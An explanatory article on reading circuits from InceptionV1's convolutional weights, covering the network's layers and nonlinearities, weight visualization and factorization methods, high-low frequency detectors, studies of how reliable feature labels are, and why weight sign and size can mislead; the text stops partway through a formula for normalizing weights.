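# Reading circuits from the convolutional weights of InceptionV1

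## InceptionV1 and the idea of reading its weights

InceptionV1 is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described it under the name GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions*, after using it to win that year's ImageNet image-recognition competition. Their entry averaged the predictions of seven such networks over many crops of each picture. The correct category was missing from its top five guesses 6.67% of the time, compared with 10.07% for a single network using one crop.

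Training on about 1.2 million labelled photographs set the network's weights, which number about 6.8 million when added up across the layers in the same paper. Between 2020 and 2021, a group led from OpenAI published a series of articles in the online journal Distill claiming that people can read these weights. According to the group, someone who knows what two connected neurons respond to can work out from the weights how the network computes the later one from the earlier one. Whether this is true depends on some fairly simple arithmetic and on exactly where the network departs from it.

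### What one neuron computes

An image enters InceptionV1 as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers (red, green and blue) at each pixel. Each later layer is also a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position. Each place in the list is a channel. Here, a neuron means one whole channel, and its activation at a position is the channel's number there.

A convolution computes each such number from a small window of the layer before. Its weights form an array with four indices: relative horizontal position, relative vertical position, input channel and output channel. Fixing the output channel picks out all the weights of one neuron. Fixing the input channel as well leaves a small flat grid, 5 by 5 for instance, with one weight for each place in the window where the input neuron might be active. Written out, the neuron $o$ at position $(x, y)$ is

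$$z_o(x,y) = b_o + \sum_{i}\sum_{u,v} W(u,v,i,o)\; a_i(x+u,\,y+v)$$

$$a_o(x,y) = \max\bigl(0,\; z_o(x,y)\bigr)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of input neuron $i$, $W$ holds the weights, and $b_o$ is the bias, a constant that training also sets. The sum $z_o$ is the pre-activation. The second line is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive value unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Neither $W$ nor $b_o$ depends on $x$ and $y$, so the network applies the same weights at every position. A first-layer neuron has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights and applies them at 12,544 positions.

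A neuron's computation is linear up to the ReLU, but the ReLU makes its weights harder to interpret. For example, a neuron with bias −1 and weights 2 and −3 has a pre-activation of 3 when its inputs are 2 and 0, so its output is also 3. Raising the second input to 1 lowers both the pre-activation and the output to 0. Raising it to 2 lowers the pre-activation to −3, but the output stays at 0, so later layers receive no change even though the weight is still −3. The ReLU acts as a gate that is on when the pre-activation is positive and off otherwise, and the image determines which gates are on.

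### The layers, and where the nonlinear steps sit

The Distill articles take their layer names from the copy of the model in Lucid, a software library for visualizing networks. The model begins with three ordinary convolutions, conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2, followed by nine composite layers, mixed3a to mixed5b. *Summit* (2019), which presents a visualization system for large networks, follows earlier interpretability work in treating these nine as the primary layers. A number after a layer's name identifies a neuron, so mixed3b 342 is channel 342 of mixed3b.

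Each mixed layer is the output of an "Inception module", in which four branches run side by side on the same input:

- a 1x1 convolution, which combines channels at a single position;
- a 1x1 convolution followed by a 3x3 convolution;
- a 1x1 convolution followed by a 5x5 convolution;
- a 3x3 max pooling followed by a 1x1 convolution.

The module then joins the four sets of output channels into one list. In mixed3b, the sets have 128, 192, 96 and 64 channels, which makes 480 neurons in total.

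The 1x1 convolutions that open the second and third branches are bottlenecks that reduce the number of weights. The layer before mixed3b, mixed3a, has 256 channels. A 5x5 convolution directly from these to the 96 outputs of the third branch would need 614,400 weights. InceptionV1 first reduces the 256 channels to 32 and runs the 5x5 convolution on those, which takes 84,992 weights in total, about a seventh as many. As a result, the file of weights contains no 5x5 grid connecting a neuron in mixed3a to a neuron in this branch of mixed3b, and the reader has to compute one by multiplying the weights of the two convolutions together.

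That multiplication would be exact without the ReLU between the two steps. Szegedy and colleagues state that every convolution in the network has a ReLU after it, including the 1x1 reductions and the 1x1 projections after the pooling. They count this as an advantage of the reductions, which then add a nonlinearity as well as reducing the number of channels. At a single position, a neuron in the 5x5 branch of mixed3b therefore receives its input through 32 × 25 = 800 bottleneck ReLUs, and different ones may be active for different images.

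Max pooling is the second nonlinear operation. It slides a window over each channel separately and keeps only the largest activation in it. Inside a module, the window moves one position at a time and the grid keeps its size. Between some layers, it moves two positions at a time, which halves the grid's height and width. Pooling has no weights. Each output is connected to whichever position in the window holds the largest value, which again depends on the image.

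The third, local response normalization, occurs only twice, near the input. It divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the activations of neighbouring channels at the same position. In the form that the PyTorch documentation gives,

$$b_c = a_c\left(k + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{c'} a_{c'}^2\right)^{-\beta}$$

where the sum runs over about $n$ channels around channel $c$, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The layer table in Szegedy and colleagues does not list this operation, but a machine-readable specification of GoogLeNet that MIT CSAIL hosts fixes its place: after the first pooling, and again after the third convolution, just before the second pooling. The table below combines the two sources, with Lucid's names for the layers.

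| Layer | Grid | Neurons | Between the previous layer's output and this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 | nothing (the input is pixels) |
| conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | max pooling, then normalization |
| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 192 | nothing |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | normalization, then max pooling |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | nothing |
| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | max pooling |
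| mixed4b | 14 × 14 | 512 | nothing |
| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | nothing |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | nothing |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 | nothing |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 | max pooling |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | nothing |

"Nothing" describes only what lies between layers. Each mixed layer also contains bottleneck ReLUs and a pooling branch. After mixed5b, the network averages each channel over the whole grid, and a final linear layer turns the 1,024 averages into scores for the 1,000 categories.

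How a neuron in InceptionV1 responds evidently depends on the normalization constants as well as the convolutional weights. In the original model file used in Lucid, the second normalization has the constants $\beta$ = 0.5 and $k$ = 2, with 0.0001 as the multiplier on the summed squares, so it divides by the square root of 2 + 0.0001 × (sum of squares). The divisor is nearly constant, and the operation nearly linear, only while that sum stays far below 20,000. A GitHub user, liv0617 (2024), reports in *fix parameters for LocalResponseNorm0 and LocalResponseNorm1* that a widely available PyTorch copy of the model had the wrong values for two of these constants. When liv0617 used the copy to repeat a published plot of how certain neurons respond to drawn curves, the result looked very different from the original. Correcting the constants brought the plot back without changing any convolutional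 weights. This is one user's account, and it includes no measure of the difference.

### Features, circuits and the claims of *Zoom In*

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the series on 10 March 2020, set out its programme as three claims, which it called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a neural network and that people can study and understand them. A feature here is a property of the image, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear, to which a neuron responds. Sometimes the response comes from a weighted combination of neurons in one layer, which the essay calls a direction. The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. A circuit is a part of the network made up of features, often fewer than a dozen, and the weights between them. The third claim, universality,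 is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

In the essay, Olah and colleagues put less weight on universality than on the other two claims. Their only support for it was what they described as anecdotal evidence that a couple of low-level features appear in several other vision networks, and they thought circuits research could survive if the claim proved false. They also noted that the third of Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells, made in 1839, was badly wrong.

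The second claim concerns the weights. Each neuron is a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer, followed by a ReLU, so if one understands the features at both ends of a connection, one ought to be able to understand the connection. The essay reports that this works better than expected: "You can literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights." Given the layout above, this description of a neuron is true of InceptionV1 only if the bottlenecks count as layers, and the essay's diagrams skip them. According to a note in the essay, the weights shown are the product of the 1x1 and the larger convolution, which ignores one ReLU.

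The argument also depends on the first claim, about which researchers disagreed. Olah and colleagues acknowledged sceptical research suggesting that image classifiers rely mostly on texture and local patterns, and that neurons which seem meaningful may mislead researchers. The dispute matters for reading weights because each weight is described using the labels given to the neurons it connects. Suppose that a weight between two neurons is large and positive, but the earlier neuron, labelled "fur", really responds to any fine-grained texture. The statement "fur excites this neuron" would then be false even though the value of the weight is correct.

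Labels for neurons most often come from feature visualization, which *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes as a way to generate examples of what a part of a network responds to. The procedure keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. It starts from an image close to noise, computes how the neuron's value would change with each pixel, adjusts every pixel in the direction that raises that value, and repeats. One of the Lucid notebooks applies the procedure to the pre-activation of a neuron in mixed5a, which is sensible because the gradient through a ReLU is zero when the ReLU is off. The notebook also generates four images at once, with a diversity term in the objective.

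Everything in the optimized image is there because it raised the neuron's value, whereas a photograph that activates the neuron shows the curve along with the rest of the scene. But the optimized image shows what activates the neuron most strongly, which may not be what usually activates it, so the series also used ImageNet photographs and drawn test images to check a label.

### Why look at weights at all

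Olah first tried to explain neurons through their weights in 2018, some time before the essay, and built tools for the purpose. Gabriel Goh then found the first recurring pattern, a use of negative weights to make a neuron more specialized, and Nick Cammarata extended the method to larger and deeper circuits. Olah presented the ideas in a keynote at the VISxAI workshop in 2019. After *Zoom In* came articles on the early layers and on particular groups of neurons, including a long study of curve detectors. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), published on 4 February 2021, was the first article devoted to the methods. It explained techniques that the earlier articles had used in passing, including "expanded weights", which are calculated by multiplying weights through several layers. Two further articles completed the series that year.

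Voss and colleagues compare the task to reverse engineering a compiled program. A compiler turns code with named variables into machine instructions without the names. Someone who has only the compiled file can see every instruction but must work out what the stored values represent before the instructions make sense. The weights correspond to the instructions, the neurons to the places where values are stored, and feature visualizations to the variable names. One can extend the comparison further than they do. Compiled programs contain conditional jumps, so which instructions run depends on the input, and the ReLUs and pooling in InceptionV1 have much the same effect.

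Researchers had long visualized the weights of the first layer, which connect directly to the red, green and blue channels and so can be viewed as images. Voss and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had turned the weights between hidden layers into meaningful algorithms. They found this surprising, given how much neuroscientists would value the same data about a brain. A map of a brain's connections shows which neurons touch, but not whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. The file that stores an artificial network's weights contains this information for every connection.

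The stronger reason to study weights is that they are the same for every image, including those nobody has tried. An activation belongs to one image, and so does an attribution, the contribution that an input makes to a neuron on that image. However many images one tries, the next may differ. Olah and colleagues got consistent results from visualizations, photographs and drawn curves when they studied the curve detectors, but they still could not exclude some rare other stimulus that makes the same neurons fire. Any such stimulus would have to act through the weights, so they inspected those and saw no sign of a second cause, though there were many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. Weights also permit a direct test, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing it.

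The weights are the same for every image, but one neuron's contribution to a later neuron is the weight between them times the earlier neuron's activation. A large weight from a neuron that is almost never active therefore has almost no effect, and a contribution of any size is lost if the later neuron's ReLU gate is off. This is easy to keep in mind for a single linear step, but over several steps, with hundreds of gates in between, the same weights can add up to different computations on different images.

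## Extracting and drawing the weights between two layers

*Visualizing Weights* describes how to choose which of the small grids of weights between pairs of neurons to look at, and how to draw them so a person can tell what they connect. The procedure starts from the four-index array $W(u,v,i,o)$.

Voss and colleagues use mixed3b 342 as an example. Fixing the output index at 342 leaves one grid of weights for each of the 256 neurons in mixed3a. Channel 342 is in the 5x5 branch, so each grid has 25 weights and the neuron has 6,400 in total. These are expanded weights, multiplied through the branch's bottleneck.

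Nobody can usefully look at 256 grids, so the next step is to rank the input neurons by the size of their weights and keep those at the top. As a grid has 25 values, its size needs a definition. The L2 norm is one choice:

$$\|W_{i,o}\| = \sqrt{\sum_{u,v} W(u,v,i,o)^2}$$

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) used this norm to find the neurons in mixed3b with the largest weights from a group of neurons in mixed3a. Squaring the weights removes their sign, so an input with large negative weights ranks as high as one with large positive weights. Ranking by the single largest weight instead would favour an input with one large weight over one with moderate weights spread across the window. With either ranking, the cut-off drops many smaller weights.

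The reader then draws each remaining grid as a small picture, with one colour for positive weights, another for negative weights and a stronger shade for larger magnitudes. A positive weight in the upper left means that the input neuron's activity up and to the left raises the output neuron's pre-activation. All the pictures need the same colour scale, or a weak connection will look as strong as a powerful one.

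So far, the drawing shows where an input matters but doesn't identify the input, so Voss and colleagues place a feature visualization of the input neuron beside each grid and one of the output neuron beside the whole set. They chose these images as labels because a program can generate them automatically and a single image often conveys a lot about a neuron.

A row of such grids is a "small multiple", a set of small charts drawn in the same format so that readers can compare them. When two groups of related neurons interact, the grids can be arranged in a table, with input neurons along one side and output neurons along the other. Voss and colleagues drew such a table for a set of curve detectors. These drawings stay closest to the stored weights because each grid still shows the weights between a single pair of neurons.

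The grids often look tidy, but this is weak evidence for any particular reading. *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (2025) splits the 3x3 grids of two other image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50, into fixed patterns that range from uniform to rapidly alternating. Before training, the weights are spread evenly over all the patterns. After training, most of their energy (the sum of their squares) is in the uniform pattern and in simple gradients, which are positive on one side and negative on the other. Many grids are therefore likely to show a clean left-right split, whatever the neurons detect.

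### One picture for each position

The same array can be cut the other way. At a fixed position $(u,v)$, neuron $o$ has one weight for every input neuron, and these weights form a vector. Feature visualization works for any weighted combination of neurons, so one can optimize an image for

$$\sum_i W(u,v,i,o)\,a_i$$

and put the result at that position in the grid. Voss and colleagues did this for a neuron that detects cars. The images in the upper part of its grid contain windows and those in the lower part contain wheels, so the neuron responds broadly to windows above wheels.

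This view summarizes a neuron quickly and uses every input, including those a ranking would drop. However, each position gets only one image. If the weights there favour two unrelated things, the image may show only one of them or a confusing mixture, and Voss and colleagues warn that the method fails for such neurons. Negative weights are also hard to see, because the optimizer avoids whatever lowers the sum. A position with tiny weights can look as vivid as one with large weights unless the drawing also marks the size of the vector.

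### Reducing the inputs to a few factors

Many input neurons have grids of similar shape, which suggests grouping them. Voss and colleagues find the groups with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). In its ordinary form, NMF approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller non-negative tables. The terms in such a product can't cancel, so the method tends to split the data into parts that add up.

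Weights can be negative, so the method needs a change. In the "one-sided" version, only the part that describes the input neurons has to be non-negative:

$$W(u,v,i,o) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} S_k(u,v,o)\,C_k(i), \qquad C_k(i) \ge 0$$

The channel factor $C_k$ lists one amount for each input neuron. The spatial factor $S_k$ has a grid for each output neuron, with values that may have either sign. Input neurons that share a factor therefore excite and inhibit the output neuron in the same spatial pattern.

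Schubert and colleagues also treat positive and negative influences separately. To do this with an ordinary NMF program, one can split the weights into positive and negative parts, remove the minus signs from the negative part, stack the two parts, and factorize them with a shared $C_k$. One then subtracts the negative half of the spatial result from the positive half.

With three factors, each position in the window has three numbers, which can be shown as amounts of red, green and blue. A neuron with hundreds of inputs then becomes one small coloured grid. Voss and colleagues drew ten neurons from the 5x5 branch of mixed4d this way. The colour given to each factor is arbitrary, so comparing neurons requires a rule that keeps the colours consistent. A screen cannot show a negative amount of red, so negative values have to be shifted or dropped. Readers need to know which was done before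 they take a dark square for a missing connection.

Two notebooks accompany the article. Olah wrote one in TensorFlow with Lucid, and Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim wrote the other in PyTorch with Captum, an interpretability library. Both are several years old and may need older versions of those libraries to run. Ranking and factorizing stored weights requires neither library, but making the labels requires a working copy of the model with the right normalization constants.

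### Weight banding

The coloured grids let a reader scan a whole layer at once, though they do not identify the inputs. In mixed5b, the last convolutional layer, the grids have horizontal stripes that look unlike anything in the earlier layers. Ludwig Schubert found the stripes by accident and thought they were a bug. Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) observe in *Weight Banding* that no individual weight in the layer is unusual, so someone studying one connection at a time could easily miss the pattern.

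A horizontal stripe means the weights vary from the top to the bottom of the window but hardly at all from left to right. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the network has learned to preserve information about vertical position, which it would otherwise lose in the final averaging. To find the cause, they trained a simplified network with six groups of convolutions and the same kind of final averaging, and it reliably developed the stripes. When they rotated the training images by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical, which rules out a numerical fault and links the pattern to the content of the photographs.

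Removing the final averaging made the stripes disappear, but the next layer then needed 49 times as many weights and the network overfitted. To the group's surprise, averaging along the rows alone removed the stripes from the last layer, but they appeared clearly in the one before it. Petrov and colleagues then trained InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 from scratch with the same changes. Rotation worked as expected in all three, but removing the averaging did not eliminate the stripes in VGG19. These experiments tie the stripes to pooling in most of the networks tested. The purpose of the stripes is still a hypothesis, because the experiments changed the conditions under which they form without measuring what information they carry.

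### The high-low frequency detectors

Factors are more informative when they are labeled. The main example is a group of fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and a smoother region on the other. Schubert and colleagues call them high-low frequency detectors. Photographs that strongly activate one of them show, for example, a microphone's metal lattice or a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background. The detectors also respond to the brushed metal of a music player beside its shiny screen, so they do not need an object's edge.

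Schubert and colleagues also measured tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response as one property of the input changes. They drew artificial images with a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other, then varied the angle of the boundary and the ratio between the frequencies. Each detector responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and their ranges together covered the full circle.

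The weights show how the network builds such a detector. Most of the strong inputs to mixed3a 110 from conv2d2 fall into two groups. One group has positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right, and the other has the reverse. The same two groups feed the other detectors, in different spatial arrangements. One group appears to respond to high-frequency texture in general and the other to low-frequency texture.

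To check the grouping, Schubert and colleagues applied one-sided NMF to the weights of six detectors and obtained a high-frequency (HF) factor and a low-frequency (LF) factor. The six detectors have 6 × 9 × 192 = 10,368 weights from conv2d2, counting a 3x3 grid for every connection. The two factors describe these weights with 2 × 192 amounts and 2 × 6 × 9 spatial values, or 492 numbers. The table gives the contributions of five neurons to each factor, for conv2d2 and for the layer before it.

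| Factor | Contributions from conv2d2 | Contributions from conv2d1 |
|---|---|---|
| HF | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 |
| LF | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 |

The neurons' contributions to each factor fall off slowly. The fifth neuron in conv2d2 contributes 59% as much as the first to the HF factor and 77% as much to the LF factor, so neither factor corresponds to a single neuron. Comparing the two rows is less meaningful because doubling every number in $C_k$ and halving every number in $S_k$ leaves the product unchanged. The larger HF values therefore do not by themselves mean that high frequencies matter more.

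Schubert and colleagues tested the factors' labels with images that each contained a single frequency, at various angles. The HF factor responded to high frequencies and the LF factor to low ones, mostly regardless of angle. In the spatial factors, HF has positive weights roughly where LF has negative ones, so each detector responds to the two kinds of texture side by side, and the arrangement of the weights determines its orientation.

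The bottleneck, a 1x1 convolution followed by a 3x3 convolution, already separates the mixing of channels from the spatial pattern, much as NMF does. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why the factors are so clear. But they found a similar pair in the weights of AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and report that the pair also appears in models without this bottleneck. They also found the detectors themselves in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network.

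Some details do not fit the simple account. The HF factor also responds slightly to bright green and magenta. The weights from conv2d2 181 to mixed3a 70 resemble those of a plain high-frequency input, even though conv2d2 181 detects a contrast between textures and its own spatial structure might be expected to matter.

Factors can also be misleading. Boundary detectors in mixed3b take input from high-low detectors facing both ways, because the fine texture may be on either side of an object's edge. Basic NMF on a boundary detector's weights puts both directions into one factor. That factor is polysemantic, meaning that it combines features that should be kept separate in an explanation.

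Another difficulty is that factors do not correspond to individual ReLUs. Each input neuron has its own ReLU, but a factor's value is a sum taken after the ReLUs, so it does not reveal which neurons are active. For example, if two neurons have contributions of 0.93 and 0.73, the factor's value is 0.93 when only the first is active, at 1, and nearly the same when only the second is active, at 1.27. Voss and colleagues point out that factors found for different neurons also divide the same layer in different ways, so a larger account of the network has to translate them back into neurons.

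### How reliable the labels are

Every labelled diagram depends on someone correctly inferring from an optimized image what a neuron responds to. If people can do this, they should be able to predict which of two new photographs activates the neuron more. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants studied optimized images for a neuron, then chose between a photograph that activated it very strongly and one that activated it very weakly. They were right 82% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When the examples were strongly activating photographs instead, they were right 92% of the time and answered faster.

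Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing neurons with especially clear visualizations made no significant difference. The number of examples mattered more. With one example, accuracy was 65% for an optimized image and 73% for a photograph. A weight diagram usually has one small image per neuron, so the 65% figure best matches a reader's situation, although the articles also supply names and explanations.

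In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether optimized images are more useful than photographs because they leave out the rest of the scene. They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron in InceptionV1, covered a square in one of two places, and asked people which version activated the neuron more. People were right 60% of the time without examples, 68% with optimized images, and 66% to 67% with photographs or other kinds of example, so optimized images helped about as much as the simpler alternatives.

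Both experiments used photographs that activate a neuron very strongly. A weight also multiplies moderate activations, so a label used to interpret the weight has to hold for those too. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, made the choice slightly harder by taking the test photographs from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Accuracy with optimized images fell almost to chance. They ran this version on ResNet-50 and a related network trained on image captions, so the size of the drop in InceptionV1 is unknown. In the easier task, none of the other eight networks they studied was more interpretable than InceptionV1.

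Weight grids also depend on where a neuron is active, whereas these tasks covered only how strongly it responds to a whole image. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), people predict where a feature will be active in a new image. The study covers six vision transformers, a newer type of network, and uses features extracted by a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Four widely used general-purpose models were less interpretable than models of the same size trained on labelled photographs, so labelling features is still a problem in newer systems.

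In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) studied images optimized for units in the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known category. At every earlier layer, they compared the activations from these images with those from photographs of the same category. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is the level between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the level between photographs of different ones. Similarity was near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only after that. An image optimized for "cat" therefore reaches the right output through activations mostly unlike those from a real cat. This is serious evidence against using such images to trace a path through the whole network, but less direct evidence about a neuron in mixed3a, which has only a few layers before it.

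The same paper includes a proof that the highest and lowest points of a function are not enough to predict its other values reliably. This holds even for a function as simple as a weighted sum of two inputs. Let both inputs range from 0 to 1, and compare

$$f(x,y) = 0.9x + 0.1y \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x,y) = 0.1x + 0.9y$$

Both functions are highest at (1, 1), with value 1, and lowest at (0, 0), with value 0, but at (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. A neuron's pre-activation is also a weighted sum, plus a bias, so even a perfect visualization could identify the neuron's inputs without revealing their weights, which are needed to tell how much each input matters. The theorem is about what the extremes alone can guarantee, and it does not imply that visualizations are usually wrong. Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can change its visualizations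 almost arbitrarily while barely affecting how it handles photographs.

They advise using feature visualizations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and combining the visualizations with photographs, as Olah and colleagues had already recommended. The label "high-low frequency detector" meets this standard fairly well, because the tuning curves cover controlled images, including some that produced weaker responses. There is less evidence for what the individual neurons in the HF factor detect, because the diagrams identify them by their optimized images.

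*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) aims to produce better images by adjusting an image until its activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those from real photographs, rather than by maximizing the neuron's activation. The method also weights each activation by its relevance to the chosen neuron, which helps to keep out background such as grass. ResNet50 correctly classified 99.9% of the images made this way for its categories, compared with 21.3% of those made with the 2017 method. The 58 participants in a user study also found the new images easier to interpret. However, the images depend on a set of reference photographs, so not everything in them is there because it raised the neuron's activation. Görgün and colleagues did not test the method on InceptionV1.

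Feature visualization can lead to the right label even when the optimized image is far outside the normal range. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the technique to a model that predicts brain activity, including in regions whose preferences neuroscientists already know. The method recovers known preferences, although its optimized image for the face area produces a predicted response about four times as strong as a photograph of a face does.

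Neurons can also be labeled with words. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to propose a concept, an image generator to illustrate it, and the network's activations to measure how well the concept fits the neuron. It records every concept it tries, so a neuron that responds to several unrelated things can receive several labels, whereas a weight diagram would usually give it one picture.

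## What a positive or negative weight says about excitation and inhibition

Once a reader has labelled the neurons at both ends of a weight, the sign shows how the earlier neuron affects the later one. According to Olah and colleagues, the earlier neuron's activity at a given position excites the later neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. In their main example, the weights from an early curve detector to a later one of similar orientation are positive along the arc that the later neuron detects, and zero or slightly negative around it. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc.

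The rule is exact, within limits, for the later neuron's pre-activation, but less reliable for its output, which the rest of the network receives.

### Where the rule is exact

At each position $(u,v)$ in the window, an input neuron $i$ contributes $W(u,v,i,o)\,a_i$ to the pre-activation. Its activation $a_i$ is the output of a ReLU, so it is never negative, and the contribution is either zero or has the same sign as the weight. A negative weight therefore cannot raise the pre-activation, whatever the image or the other inputs.

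In the first layer, where the inputs are pixels, a negative weight does not always inhibit. Image models usually subtract an average from the pixel values, which makes dark pixels negative, so a negative weight on a dark pixel raises the sum. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* that the images that most inhibit a feature in conv2d0 are roughly the most exciting ones with the colours reversed, such as black above orange instead of orange above black.

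They found no such relationship in later layers. They showed 48 people six image crops that strongly excite a feature, then asked them to pick the most exciting and the most inhibiting crop from nine others. People were good at picking the exciting crop in conv2d0, mixed4a and mixed5a, but significantly better at picking the inhibiting one in conv2d0 than in the other two layers. So knowing what excites a later neuron gives little idea of what inhibits it.

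Pooling and normalization never produce negative values from non-negative ones, so they don't change the sign of any contribution. But normalization reduces the value that the weight multiplies when neighbouring channels are strongly active, an effect that *Brain-inspired algorithms for processing of visual data* (2021) describes as lateral inhibition. In the second normalization, raising the sum of squares from 0 to 20,000 cuts a neighbour's normalized value by 29%. A neuron in conv2d2 can therefore lower the pre-activation of a neuron in mixed3a even if the weight between them is zero.

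The rule is also only approximate for weights multiplied through a bottleneck, which has a ReLU of its own.

### Thresholds and the output

Consider again a neuron with weights 2 and −3 and bias −1, and call its inputs $A$ and $B$:

$$\text{output} = \mathrm{ReLU}(2A - 3B - 1)$$

With $A = 1$ and $B = 0$, the pre-activation and the output are both 1. Setting $B$ to 1 lowers the pre-activation to −2 and the output to 0. The output falls by only 1, although $B$ contributes −3. With $A = 0$, setting $B$ to 1 lowers the pre-activation from −1 to −4, but the output stays at 0 because the neuron was already off.

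A negative weight can also be understood as raising a threshold. The output is positive only when

$$A > \frac{1 + 3B}{2}$$

so $A$ must exceed 0.5 when $B$ is 0, and 2 when $B$ is 1. The same threshold limits excitation: raising $A$ from 0 to 0.4 increases the pre-activation, as the rule predicts, but leaves the output at 0.

Neurons in InceptionV1 can be below their firing threshold of zero most of the time. The curve detector mixed3b 379, for example, has a mean pre-activation of about −200 over ImageNet images and fires in only 11% of cases. In the other 89%, further inhibition has no effect on later layers, and excitation has an effect only if it raises the pre-activation above zero. When the neuron fires, its activations roughly follow an exponential distribution, so strong activations are much rarer than weak ones.

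The most negative values come from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation, while straight lines and images without arcs tend to give values near zero. The ReLU outputs zero for all the negative values.

### Weight, attribution and gradient

People describe a connection by its weight, its attribution or its gradient. Attribution, within one linear step, is the weight times the input's activation on a particular image. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the input increases slightly. For a single neuron, the gradient equals the weight if the gate is on and zero if it is off. The table compares the three for input $B$ in the example. The last column gives the actual effect of $B$, which is the output with $B$ at the value shown minus the output with $B$ set to 0.

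| $A$ | $B$ | Output | Weight | Attribution | Gradient | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The attribution correctly gives $B$'s contribution to the pre-activation in every row, but it matches the effect on the output only when $B$ is absent or when the neuron would be on both with and without $B$. The gradient is most misleading in the second row, where it is zero even though $B$ is the reason the neuron is off. Judging by the gradient, turning $B$ on in the first row would lower the output by 3, but the real drop is 1.

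Hamblin and colleagues calculate attribution as the gradient times the activation. In a linear step this equals weight times activation, but it can be applied across several layers. They use the gradient of the value before the final ReLU, so a neuron that is off can still have non-zero attributions. To check whether the attributions account for the whole value, they summed them for 20 category scores on the ImageNet validation images. The sums correlated almost perfectly with the scores when calculated from the activations of most layers, but much less well when calculated from the pixels. A constant difference between the sums and the scores would not affect the correlation, so the two may not be equal.

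### Why a larger weight need not matter more

Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \qquad \text{for } c > 0$$

Suppose someone multiplies the example neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10, so that it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(20A - 30B - 10)$. Its output is then ten times as large on every image. If they also divide all its outgoing weights by 10, the next layer receives the same input as before, so the network computes the same function. But a drawing of the weights now shows −30 where it used to show −3.

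*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that multiplying the incoming weights and bias of any neuron in a fully connected ReLU network by a positive factor, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor, leaves the network's output unchanged. The same argument applies to a convolutional channel. Max pooling does not interfere because it also passes on positive factors unchanged, as *The Representation Theory of Neural Networks* (2020) notes. In InceptionV1, the exceptions are conv2d0 and conv2d2, which feed into the two normalizations. Multiplying one of their channels by 10 multiplies its square in the divisor by 100, which changes the neighbouring channels too.

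*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) concludes that any quantity that changes under such a rescaling describes the chosen parameters, not the function the network has learned. Rescaling changes the size of a single weight but not its sign, because the factor has to be positive. A negative factor would require a different activation function, one that keeps negative values and sets positive ones to zero.

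To compare sizes, one can therefore multiply each weight by the typical activation of its input neuron. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that neuron's activation over many images, and $\sigma_o$ is the standard deviation of the later neuron's pre-activation, then

$$\widetilde W(u,v,i,o) = W(u,v,i,o)\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_o}$$

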